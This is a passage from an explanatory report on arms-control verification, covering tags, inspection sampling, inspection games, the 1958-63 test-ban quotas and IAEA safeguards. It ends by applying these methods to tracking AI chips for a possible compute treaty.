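- Transfer. If tags can move between items, the owner can put them on whichever tanks the inspectors are about to see. The tag therefore belongs on an essential part that is hard to swap, such as a tank's turret. An owner could unbolt a tagged fender and use it to escort one tank after another to a secret warehouse.
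- Removal. A tag may come off, as long as it shows that it has. Part of it could change color, for example, on contact with the solvent that dissolves its glue.

A tag also has to survive heat, cold and vibration, and it must not disclose more than the inspectors need. Radio beacons on tanks would let satellites count them, but missiles could also home in on the beacons. To reassure the owner, the inspecting side could supply twice as many tags as necessary and let the owner take apart a randomly chosen half.

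Reading a glitter pattern takes time, so at a site with 100 guns, inspectors would check that every gun had a number but examine the pattern on only a few.

Tags can't expose a stockpile that inspectors never see. An owner could train its crews on tagged tanks and keep untagged ones hidden until a war. But the untagged tanks would have to stay away from every depot, workshop and training ground that inspectors might visit, so the owner would need a second, secret set of facilities.

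Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would ever find an untagged weapon during a visit. An owner who knew one was at the site would make up an excuse to delay or refuse the inspection. So the evidence would probably be a refusal, which is much easier to explain away than an untagged missile.

### The buddy tag

Governments may not allow anyone to attach a foreign device to a nuclear warhead. In the early 1990s the Sandia laboratory proposed a way around this, the *buddy tag*, which stays near the item instead of on it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, a joint project of Sandia and Princeton University, adapted the idea from missiles to warheads and built a prototype. Inspections would work like this:

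1. The inspecting side gives the host one tag for each declared warhead.
2. The host keeps the tags near the warheads. When a warhead moves to another site, a tag goes with it.
3. The inspecting side names a site. The host stops traffic in and out, and switches on the tags there within a short time limit.
4. A motion sensor in each tag registers whether anyone moves it.
5. When the inspectors arrive, perhaps a day or two later, they make sure that the tags are genuine and that nobody has opened or moved them.
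6. They count the tags and then count the warheads by eye, without touching them. Too few tags means too many warheads.

Unlike an ordinary tag, which has to stay on its item, a buddy tag only has to show that it was already at the site when the inspecting side named the site. The host can therefore pair any tag with any warhead, and the inspectors can't follow a particular warhead from base to base.

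Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016), in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, give the example of a country that declares 50 warheads but has 60, stored at two sites, so it is ten tags short. If both sites are short, a visit to either one exposes the violation. But the country could put the whole shortage at one site and have an even chance of passing a single visit. With 20 sites, that chance would be 95%, because the tags reveal a surplus only at the inspected site.

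The prototype tag was meant to signal if it moved more than a meter and to ignore movements under 75 centimeters, though the team called these distances somewhat arbitrary. Its motion sensor cost several thousand dollars. Its batteries lasted a little over a day, while the goal was a tag that would last ten years. This is one reason to switch the tags on only when an inspection begins.

Three outside and in-house experts reviewed the design for DeLand and colleagues. They said it was still difficult to tell deliberate movement from other motion. One suggested a satellite navigation receiver costing less than $20, which would miss a move of one meter but would show that a tag had come from a site many kilometers away. The reviewers also stressed that the scheme needs separate monitoring to ensure no surplus warheads leave the site before the inspectors arrive. DeLand and colleagues did not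 work out how to do that.

Some critics asked what the tags add to a declaration of how many warheads are at each site. The team replied that a site's declaration can be correct without revealing anything about the total, whereas a tag is evidence that a warhead belongs to the permitted total. Buddy tags might work even if the host refused to say where its warheads were.

Richard Garwin described another way to keep locations secret. The host makes a list with one line per warhead but hands over only a *hash* of each line, a short code that a public formula computes from the text. An inspector picks a hash at random. The host reveals the matching line and freezes that warhead in place, and the inspector confirms that the line produces that hash. Like the covered balls in the MX study, this commits the host to a declaration without disclosing it. But a host who could find two lines with the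 same hash could reveal whichever one suited it. Garwin suggested a formula called SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a scheme today would need a newer formula.

None of this prevents the host from putting a dummy next to each tag and hiding the real warhead elsewhere. Critics raised this problem repeatedly, and Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic buddy tag would not catch it. One remedy is for inspectors to measure radiation from a random sample of the warheads, but that would make inspections more intrusive, and the measurements could be wrong.

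### When a check can miss a fake

The sampling formulas so far assume that the inspector recognizes every defect she draws. Let q be the chance that she does, which the IAEA calls the identification probability. If a share f of a large stock is defective, each check has a probability of about qf of both landing on a defect and recognizing it. The chance that n checks all fail to do so is (1 − qf)^n, so the detection probability is

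1 − (1 − qf)^n

Suppose that 1% of the machines in a very large warehouse are dummies and the inspector checks 229 of them.

| Chance of recognizing a dummy (q) | Detection probability with 229 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 230 |
| 0.5 | 68% | about 460 |
| 0.05 | 11% | about 4,600 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

Halving q doubles the number of checks an inspector needs. If q is zero, the formula becomes 1 − 1^n, which is zero for any n. For example, an inspector who counts crates without opening them will never discover that some are empty, even if she counts every crate.

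The IAEA commonly plans samples to have a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of including a defect, and cautions that the chance of detecting the defect may be lower.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, so that one dummy passing doesn't change the chance that the next one will. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose that the dummies are all identical and there is a 50% chance that they are good enough to fool her every time. Then 229 checks have only a 45% chance of exposing them, not 68%, and she can't raise it above 50% without a different kind of test, however many items she checks.

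An inspector can also miss an item. Fetter and Garwin imagine 100 untagged missiles on trucks in a large deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting each missile there. That gives it a 0.2% chance of finding any particular untagged missile and about an 18% chance of finding at least one. Eight inspections over two years have about an 80% chance of finding at least one, however many legal missiles there are. But this works only if the untagged missiles are scattered. If all 100 were parked in the same 1%, eight inspections would have less than an 8% chance of covering it.

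The size of q depends on how the host has cheated. Richard Garwin compares two ways to check that a container holds a real warhead. One, an *attribute* test, looks for a general property, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. If some genuine warheads contain 4 kg and others 6 kg, the minimum has to be below 4 kg, so a host could remove 2 kg from a warhead containing 6 kg and still pass, which means q is zero for that fraud.

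A *template* test compares the radiation from an item with a detailed recording from a genuine warhead of the same type. In measurements Garwin reports, a Sandia system could tell 15 bombs and bomb components apart, except for two that were almost identical. The recording would reveal design secrets, so the instrument shows only a red or green light. Inspectors then need to be sure that it doesn't show green for every item.

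### Gross, partial and bias defects

An empty container is a gross defect, and a half-full one is a partial defect. The IAEA also recognizes a *bias defect*, in which only a small fraction of the material is missing, such as a few percent.

Inspectors need a different instrument for each kind. A quick radiation test detects an empty container, but only a slow, expensive measurement detects one that is 6% short. Inspectors need only a few of the slow measurements because, as in the fuel plant, a thief who takes less from each container has to tamper with more containers to steal the same amount.

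The earlier store of 360 containers, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium, shows how this works. Suppose a quick test detects any loss of half or more, a better instrument detects any loss of a tenth or more, and laboratory analysis detects even smaller losses. The thief wants 8 kg, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of catching him.

| What he takes from each container | Containers he has to tamper with | Sample needed | Cheapest test that detects it |
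|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22 | 48 | Quick test |
| Just under half | 43 | 25 | Better instrument |
| Just under a tenth | 214 | 6 | Laboratory analysis |

Inspectors therefore select 48 containers. They send samples from six to the laboratory, measure another 19 with the better instrument and give the remaining 23 the quick test. The more precise methods also detect the larger thefts, so each of the three samples is big enough. If the inspectors gave all 48 only the quick test, a thief who took just under half from each container would certainly escape detection.

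To get 8 kg, a thief would have to take about 6% from each container even if he tampered with all 360. The laboratory therefore has to be able to detect a 6% loss, but greater sensitivity wouldn't help it detect a theft of this size.

The IAEA calls this a nested sampling plan. It divides the total sample among two or three methods and keeps the most precise measurements to a minimum.

### False alarms

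A check can also flag a good item as a defect. The IAEA generally sets the probability of such a false alarm low, for example at 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies its staff have to investigate. At that rate, 229 checks of a fully compliant stock will still produce about two false alarms on average, with a 90% chance of at least one.

This makes it useless to treat any alarm as a violation. If the inspector recognizes every defect, an owner with 1% of his machines missing has a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm, but an honest owner has a 90% chance. An alarm therefore hardly changes the odds that the owner is cheating.

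She could ignore the first few alarms and accuse the owner only if there were five or more. That would cut the chance of accusing an honest owner to about 8%, but she would catch the cheat slightly less than half the time. Following up each alarm with a second, independent test would be better. If the second test also has a 1% error rate, a good item will fail both only once in 10,000 checks. The chance of a confirmed false alarm in the whole sample is then about 2%, and she loses few real defects as long as the second test is good at recognizing them.

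The second test has to have different sources of error from the first. If a scanner misreads a scratched label, scanning it again will probably give the same wrong number. The inspector also has to seal the item or keep it in sight until the second test, because otherwise the owner could replace it. If the second test confirms the defect, the IAEA has a follow-up sampling plan that sets how many more items to check.

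A high rate of false alarms can also help a cheat. Fetter and Garwin warned that an owner might deliberately cause false alarms before bringing out illegal weapons, so that the inspecting side would dismiss the genuine alarms as false too.

### What AI chips and servers carry

AI chips already come with identifiers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gives each of its data-center chips a serial number that software can read. Since the H100, introduced in 2022, each of its leading AI chips has also contained a unique private cryptographic key. An inspector can send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed reply that it could not have produced without the key. A certificate from Nvidia confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

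Servers have a serial number on the case and usually another stored in a management controller, a small built-in computer that technicians can use to run the server remotely. These identifiers differ greatly in how well they resist the attacks that Fetter and Garwin described.

| Identifier | How an inspector reads it | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the server's case | By eye | Move the label to an empty or cheaper server |
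| Number stored in the server | With software | Rewrite it with maintenance tools |
| Number reported by the chip | With software, while the server is running | Make the owner's computer display a false number |
| Reply signed with the chip's key | With a random number, while the server is running | Relay the question to a genuine chip elsewhere, or extract the key |

An inspector who only reads labels will almost never recognize a dummy with a genuine label, and dummy servers have already featured in a smuggling case involving the American server maker Super Micro. A signed reply from the chip is much harder to fake. The signing key is inside the chip, so it is also difficult to transfer, like a tag on a tank's turret.

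The signature proves that a genuine chip responded, but not that it was the one in front of the inspector. To rule out a relayed response from another chip, she would have to connect her own equipment to the server and cut off its other connections, which would interrupt whatever job it was running. Chips in storage can't respond until somebody installs them. It is also uncertain how well the keys would resist attack by a government with its own chip laboratories.

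A treaty tag marks an item as permitted, and there are only as many tags as permitted items. But Nvidia gives every chip a serial number and a key, so a smuggled chip can sign a reply just as a legal one can. The inspector needs a list of which chips belong where, such as the registry that CNAS proposed. With such a list, finding a chip with a genuine key in the wrong building would prove a violation as conclusively as finding an untagged tank.

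Inspectors can also use signed replies to detect missing chips without opening a server's case. If the owner has removed two of the eight chips, only six will reply.

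## When the inspected side plans around the inspections

A factory drill that makes every fiftieth hole off-center does so no matter when anyone checks, so a quality inspector can come at nine every Monday and still measure how often it fails. But a warehouse owner who learns that the inspector comes on Mondays can fill his empty shelves by Sunday night.

*Inspection games* are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule and plans around the inspections. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from quality control, which has no strategic adversary. The first serious work on inspection games came in the early 1960s and concerned arms control. It included Dresher's 1962 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization.

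### Leaving no safe choice

Suppose the owner has hidden surplus machines in one of ten locked rooms, and the inspector has time to open only one. If she is equally likely to choose any room, she has a 10% chance of finding the machines wherever they are. If she opens the room by the loading dock half the time and chooses evenly among the other nine otherwise, each of those nine has only a 5.6% chance of being opened, and an owner who knows her habit will use one of them. When all ten rooms are equally likely, knowing how she chooses doesn't help him.

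A violator can also choose between methods of cheating, much as the deployer in the MX study could choose its best lie. In *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options*, a 1989 report from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, Edmunds and Strait assume that the violator takes the route that inspectors are least likely to detect. In their small example, a country makes missile parts by method A or B, assembles them by method C or D, and then deploys the missile. Its chance of escaping detection is 80% with A, 90% with B, 70% with C, 60% with D and 90% during deployment. Its best route is B and then C, which gives it a 57% chance of escaping detection at all three stages.

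If new sensors cut the chance of escaping detection with method A to 40%, the inspectors gain nothing, because the country would not have used A anyway. If the sensors cut the chance with B to 40%, the country switches to A and still has a 50% chance overall. But if they cut the chance at deployment, which every route includes, to 40%, the country's best overall chance falls to 25%. The value of a check therefore depends on how the violator responds. Edmunds and Strait acknowledge that the probabilities in such a calculation are experts' subjective judgments.

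Inspectors may also have to divide their effort between two countries. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, the best division depends on how detection improves with effort. If half the effort gives a 20% chance of detection in one country and all of it gives 80%, inspectors should put all of it into one country chosen at random. Each country then faces a 40% chance of detection instead of 20%. If half the effort gives 60%, they should split it evenly.

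### Dresher's game

Dresher applied the same reasoning to time. His game has n periods and m inspections. The violator breaks the rule at most once and can count the inspector's visits as they happen. She catches a violation if she inspects in that period and misses it otherwise. The violator scores +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying. The inspector's score is the negative of his.

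Take two months and one inspection. The table gives the violator's score for each combination of choices in January.

| | He violates in January | He waits |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects in January | −1 | +1 |
| She doesn't inspect in January | +1 | 0 |

If the inspected party waits and the inspector has already used her only inspection, he can safely violate in February. If she hasn't, she will certainly come then, so he complies.

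Let p be the chance that she inspects in January. Violating in January earns him (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, while waiting earns him p. She minimizes what he can earn by making the two equal, which gives p = 1/3 and earns him an average of 1/3 whichever he chooses. If she tossed a fair coin instead, he could average 1/2 by waiting. He should also violate in January with probability 1/3, because with any other probability, she could hold his average below 1/3. The average score when both sides play as well as they can, here 1/3, is the *value* of the game.

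Longer games build on shorter ones. With three months and one inspection, the two players begin February either with no inspections left, which is worth 1 to him, or with one left, which is worth 1/3. Violating in January and waiting are equally good when 1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3. This gives p = 1/4 and a value of 1/2. Continuing in this way leads to Dresher's general formula for the value to the violator,

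C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, confirms the formula as a special case of a theorem that allows several violations with different rewards.

With two inspections in 12 months, the value is 55/79, or about 0.70. With six, it is 462/2,510, or about 0.18. These are average scores, not chances of escape. A violator who acts in January has an 85% chance of escaping with two inspections and 59% with six.

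The best plan makes inspection more likely in some months than in others. Suppose the inspector instead picks six of the 12 months at random, with equal chances. Half the time she will have used all six visits by the end of November, and an owner who has counted them can safely violate in December. The other half of the time he complies, so he earns 0.5 on average. The next table compares the two plans, assuming he makes his best reply to each.

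| Inspections in 12 months | Value to the violator under her best plan | Value if she draws the months evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Under the best plan, the inspector holds some visits back. If she starts with six, she has an 82% chance of still having one left for December. Choosing dates at random with equal probability is good enough if the owner can't tell when she has visited, but owners usually can when inspectors come in person.

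Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an average frequency instead of a fixed number. If the inspector tossed a coin each month to decide whether to visit, she would still make six visits a year on average, but she could never run out of visits. The owner would face a 50% chance of an inspection every month, and the value to him would be zero.

### How much detection deters

Dresher's scores make the penalty for being caught equal to the gain from getting away with it. In general, suppose a violator gains g if he escapes and loses c if inspectors catch him, compared with complying. If the detection probability is p, cheating earns him (1 − p)g − pc on average. He does better to comply when this is negative, which happens when

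p > g / (g + c)

The detection probability must therefore exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition in terms of the chance of missing a violation.

If the penalty equals the gain, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of detection to deter a violation. If the penalty is four times the gain, they need more than 20%, and if it is 99 times the gain, about 1% is enough. So a few inspections can deter a violator who has a lot to lose, even if they would probably miss him.

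Avenhaus applied this to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. The right share of passengers to check is the fare a dodger saves divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 would mean checking one passenger in 20. He writes that the real figures for Munich roughly fitted the rule, so the fines should have paid for the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors in time, which would mean the checks were not random for them.

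The condition also implies that more inspection is needed where cheating offers a larger gain. If the gain is three times the penalty in one part of a stock and equal to the penalty in another, inspectors need a detection probability above 75% in the first and 50% in the second. Selecting from all parts with equal probability is therefore right only where the possible gains are equal.

If the penalty is zero, even a 99% chance of detection is too low to deter a violator. If he comes out ahead even when caught, no detection probability is high enough. A government would be in this position if it could win a war with its hidden missiles before anyone responded, since the other side would have nothing left to punish it with.

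Earlier detection can help if the violator's gain builds up gradually. Avenhaus describes such a model, which he worked on with Morton Canty. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, but the violator's gain grows as long as he goes undetected. With no other visits, he complies only if the penalty exceeds a full year's gain. One extra visit halfway through the year, if it is certain to find a violation, reduces the necessary penalty to half a year's gain. If the extra visit has only a 50% chance of finding a violation, it should come after four months, and the penalty must be at least two-thirds of a year's gain.

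### False alarms and announced odds

False alarms make deterrence harder because they hurt a state that complies. In Avenhaus's model, the detection probability must exceed (g + fa)/(g + c), where g is the gain from undetected cheating, c is the penalty for being caught, a is the chance of a false alarm, and f is the harm a false alarm does to a complying state. If g is 1 and c is 4, the threshold is 20% without false alarms. If a is 10% and f is 2, it rises to 24%.

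False alarms also give the inspector a reason not to inspect. If she were sure the state was complying, an inspection could only produce a false alarm, so she would stop inspecting, and then the state would cheat. The only stable outcome is that she sometimes inspects and the state sometimes cheats. Suppose her inspections detect 50% of violations and have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and she considers missing a violation instead of catching it five times as bad as a false alarm. By Avenhaus's formula, the state then cheats about 2% of the time.

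The inspector can do better by announcing her plan and committing to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. She announces the odds of an inspection but keeps the dates secret, perhaps by using a roulette wheel that both sides can examine. In Avenhaus's version, she promises always to inspect and chooses how sensitive her test will be. A more sensitive test detects more violations but causes more false alarms, so she picks the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating, and the state complies. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar result for inspections repeated over time.

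In von Stengel's version, the violator complies as long as the inspector has visits left and cheats when they run out. In the game with two months and one inspection, he then violates one time in three, compared with five times in nine without the announcement. But she never catches him, because he violates only when she can't come. The announcement also has to bind her, since an inspector who expects compliance is always tempted to skip the visit.

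### The test-ban quotas

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismic readings did not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Western governments wanted the right to inspect the sites of some unidentified seismic events each year. This is one of the examples in Dresher's paper.

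TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, American diplomatic records and a letter by the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, give the yearly quotas each side proposed.

| Date | Western proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February to April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | set aside | 0 |

Dean (1963) explains the technical basis for the range of 12 to 20 inspections in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated that their country had no more than 60 of these events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so the proposal allowed up to 20 inspections for 100 events. Dean lowered the number to between eight and ten after results from Vela, an American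 research program, suggested that better instruments would leave fewer events unidentified.

The next table shows what such quotas could achieve if there were 60 unidentified events, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit to the site of a secret test always exposed it. The last column applies the deterrence condition to a single test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of exposing one secret test | Chance of exposing at least one of five | Penalty needed to deter one test |
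|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 19 times the gain |
| 7 | 12% | 47% | 8 times the gain |
| 10 | 17% | 61% | 5 times the gain |
| 12 | 20% | 69% | 4 times the gain |

In practice inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first, which would have improved the odds. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) told the Soviet leader that an unidentified event in a region with few earthquakes would be highly suspicious. He therefore objected to limiting inspections to earthquake zones.

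Dean also argued that with only two or three inspections a year "there would really only be one," because the United States could never risk having none left, and after the first visit there would always be a debate about whether it could use the others. Dresher's inspector holds visits back for the same reason.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on the number of inspections in early 1963. Khrushchev had written in December that he would accept two or three, apparently believing that Dean had offered between two and four. Dean denied this and wrote that he had mentioned only eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he said that the talks had been informal and without an interpreter, and that only two of the eight to ten inspections had to be in areas without earthquakes. His aide confirmed his figures. Khrushchev therefore thought he had made the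 final concession, while Kennedy had hoped he would raise his offer in return for the lower American figure. The two sides held ten private meetings that January, which the Soviet Union ended without a deal.

In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve." According to their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), the talks were also deadlocked because Khrushchev wanted to settle the number first, while the Western leaders wanted to settle first how the inspections would work. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, which a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put at probably 30 inspections over seven years.

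In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. As a compromise, he suggested that the United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two for the islands alone. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a national quota of five. The share of events inspected would indeed be similar. If 23 of 60 events are in the islands, two inspections there cover about 9% of them, and three elsewhere cover 8% of the rest, compared with 8% everywhere under a quota of five.

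Wiesner also proposed pooling the visits over five years, with 15 for the whole country and ten for the islands. The Soviet Union had objected that the United States could use up a pooled quota in one year and then break the treaty, so he added yearly limits of four visits for the country and three for the islands. Pooling would mainly have let inspectors make more visits in a suspicious year. Replacing three visits in each 12 months with 15 in 60 months lowers the value of a violation only from 0.55 to 0.51 by Dresher's formula, even without yearly limits.

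None of this led to an agreement. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections at all. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and underground testing continued.

A better statistical argument would probably not have saved the total ban, because only one side was using statistics to set the number of inspections. Dean wanted a quota proportional to the number of unidentified events. Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only for the sake of agreement. He regarded any more as spying. The Western governments feared that weak controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Statistics also could not have settled the choice between three and seven inspections. According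 to the table, that choice mattered mainly if the Soviet government expected a penalty of between eight and 19 times its gain from a test, and nobody in Washington could measure what it expected.

### Doubts about the model

Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists often criticized analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it had ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

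The objection that inspectors don't know the payoffs is harder to answer. Wiesner couldn't tell whether Khrushchev didn't want a test ban, was bargaining hard or couldn't go above three inspections for internal political reasons. In the RAND study *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, Averch (1963) warned that it might be hard to distinguish a Soviet Union seeking superiority from one seeking a stable balance.

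But inspectors can often choose a good plan without this knowledge. Avenhaus and Krieger explain in their book that if inspectors assume the other side will cheat and try only to catch it as soon as possible, the best plan depends on technical matters such as detection probabilities. Von Stengel found that the inspector's best plan stays the same however many violations the other side intends and whatever they are worth, provided that the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain. Inspectors still need to know the payoffs to judge whether the plan will deter anyone. They can leave that judgment to governments by reporting, for example, that a 20% chance of detection should deter anyone whose loss if caught would be more than four times their gain if not caught.

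Governments are also not single players who calculate odds. A general might cheat without telling the president, or a minister might be sure that inspectors will never find anything. Such people may ignore the deterrence condition, but the detection odds still apply to them. If a random plan limits a clever violator to a certain average score, a careless one can't do better on average. If the general stores his surplus in the most convenient room, the inspector still has a one-in-ten chance of opening it.

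Finally, other governments may be reluctant to punish a violation, especially if the evidence is ambiguous or they need the violator's help with something else. The penalty in the formula should be the one the violator expects. If the full penalty is nine times the gain, a detection probability of just over 10% is enough. If the violator thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will impose it, the detection probability must be about 31%. Some consequences are politically easier to impose than sanctions. Von Stengel notes that an identified violator may face much tighter surveillance, which would make the next violation harder to hide.

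## What lies outside the declared sites

A random sample provides no evidence about items and places missing from the sampling frame. If the building with ten locked rooms also has an eleventh that isn't on the inspector's plan, she could open the other ten every day and never find the machines in the eleventh.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in place. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at sites it had never declared. Most of this became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights.

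The declared fuel was there, so the sampling was not at fault. Baker attributes the failure to a system designed around declared facilities, which repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each of those cases, the program was discovered or abandoned before the state had a weapon, but Iraq came close.

Inspectors with wider rights still had to act quickly. In June 1991 Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while trucks carrying enrichment equipment drove away. The inspectors photographed the trucks.

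### The right to look elsewhere

The IAEA's main response to Iraq was the additional protocol, and its board approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on the fuel cycle and every building on a nuclear site. A secret program needs ore, parts and researchers too, so a longer declaration gives the agency more chances to notice an inconsistency.

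Inspectors can also ask to see any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already visiting the site. Elsewhere, the agency can name a location and ask to take environmental samples there, although a state that can't grant access may offer another way to settle the question. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are very hard to clean up, so the samples can reveal past work. A day's notice therefore weakens this kind of check less than it weakens a warehouse inspection, where the owner only has to move machines.

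According to Baker, investigating a suspect site is politically much easier under the protocol, and such investigations are much more frequent. Baker also finds that safeguards with the protocol have had no known major failure. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there had been three and inspectors had caught them all, the true chance of missing one could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Any program that nobody discovered would also be missing from the record.

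The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Several governments have accused others of keeping chemical weapons, but none is known to have made such a request.

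One reason may be the timetable, which gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and then up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter. Inspectors can monitor the exits for much of that time, but five days is long enough to clear out a laboratory. If they find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear a suspect that may be guilty. Naming the building could also reveal which spy or satellite identified it, and the accused may respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The first use of the right will also look more hostile the longer it goes unused.

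The IAEA has had a similar difficulty with special inspections. When it asked in 1993 to see two sites in North Korea, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was informative, but the inspectors still could not see the sites.

### Subtracting the declared stock from production

Where inspectors can't search everywhere, accounts can still limit how much could be hidden. Everything that factories have made is at a declared place, scrapped or somewhere else, so

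hidden stock = number made − number scrapped − number verified at declared places

Suppose factories have sold 1,000,000 machines in a country, nobody has scrapped any, and owners declare 950,000. If both figures are exact, 50,000 machines are hidden. But the inspector has checked only 300 of the declared machines. She found them all, so by the rule of three, up to 1% of the declared stock, or 9,500 machines, could be missing. The production figure may be wrong too. The table shows the largest hidden stock consistent with the evidence.

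| Possible error in the production figure | After 300 clean checks | After 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,500 | 50,950 |
| 1% | 69,500 | 60,950 |
| 5% | 109,500 | 100,950 |

Making ten times as many checks lowers the limit by 8,550 machines, while cutting the possible error in the production records from 5% to 1% lowers it by 40,000. An inspector in this position should therefore spend her next month at the factories rather than in the warehouses. With a 5% error, she can't be sure that anything is hidden, because the factories may have made only the 950,000 machines that the owners declared.

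The error matters because the hidden stock is a small difference between two large numbers. Such differences also arise when the owner is honest. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, the books showed 2.8 tonnes more than staff could find. That was about 2.5% of the 111 tonnes the country had made or acquired since the 1940s, but it equals 350 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The department attributed the gap mainly to poor measurements and to material left in pipes and waste.

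An uncounted remainder also matters more when a treaty makes deeper cuts. Suppose an owner has 1,000 machines, of which 50 were never counted, and the treaty removes 90% of the 950 that were. The owner keeps 95 counted machines and 50 uncounted ones. That makes 145, which is 45% more than the 100 the treaty was supposed to leave.

| Cut required by the treaty | Machines it should leave | Machines left if 5% were never counted |
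|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 525 |
| 90% | 100 | 145 |
| 99% | 10 | about 60 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

An accounting error that hardly matters under a modest limit can therefore defeat a near-total ban.

### How many AI chips are unaccounted for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) attempts this subtraction for AI chips. It uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that much of this remainder could also be traced, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for." They give no calculation for this figure, so it is best treated as a guess.

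The figures almost certainly measure computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million *H100-equivalents*, a unit that weights each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *FAQ* counts Google's TPUv7, for example, as about 2.3 H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could be about 430,000 TPUv7s, or around three million A100s, the model before the H100. Inspectors would have to convert computing power into a number of items before drawing a sample, just as the IAEA converts kilograms into containers.

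A "traced" chip has a known buyer, such as Microsoft, but not necessarily a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15% of the total, or about three million H100-equivalents. Some of the rest were not yet in use because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were operating at the end of 2025.

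However, most of the 3.36 million are probably not deliberately hidden. The "other" owners include dozens of small cloud companies, firms that run their own models, and national laboratories. CoreWeave, a cloud company in this group, had 850 megawatts of active data centers. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask these owners for a declaration.

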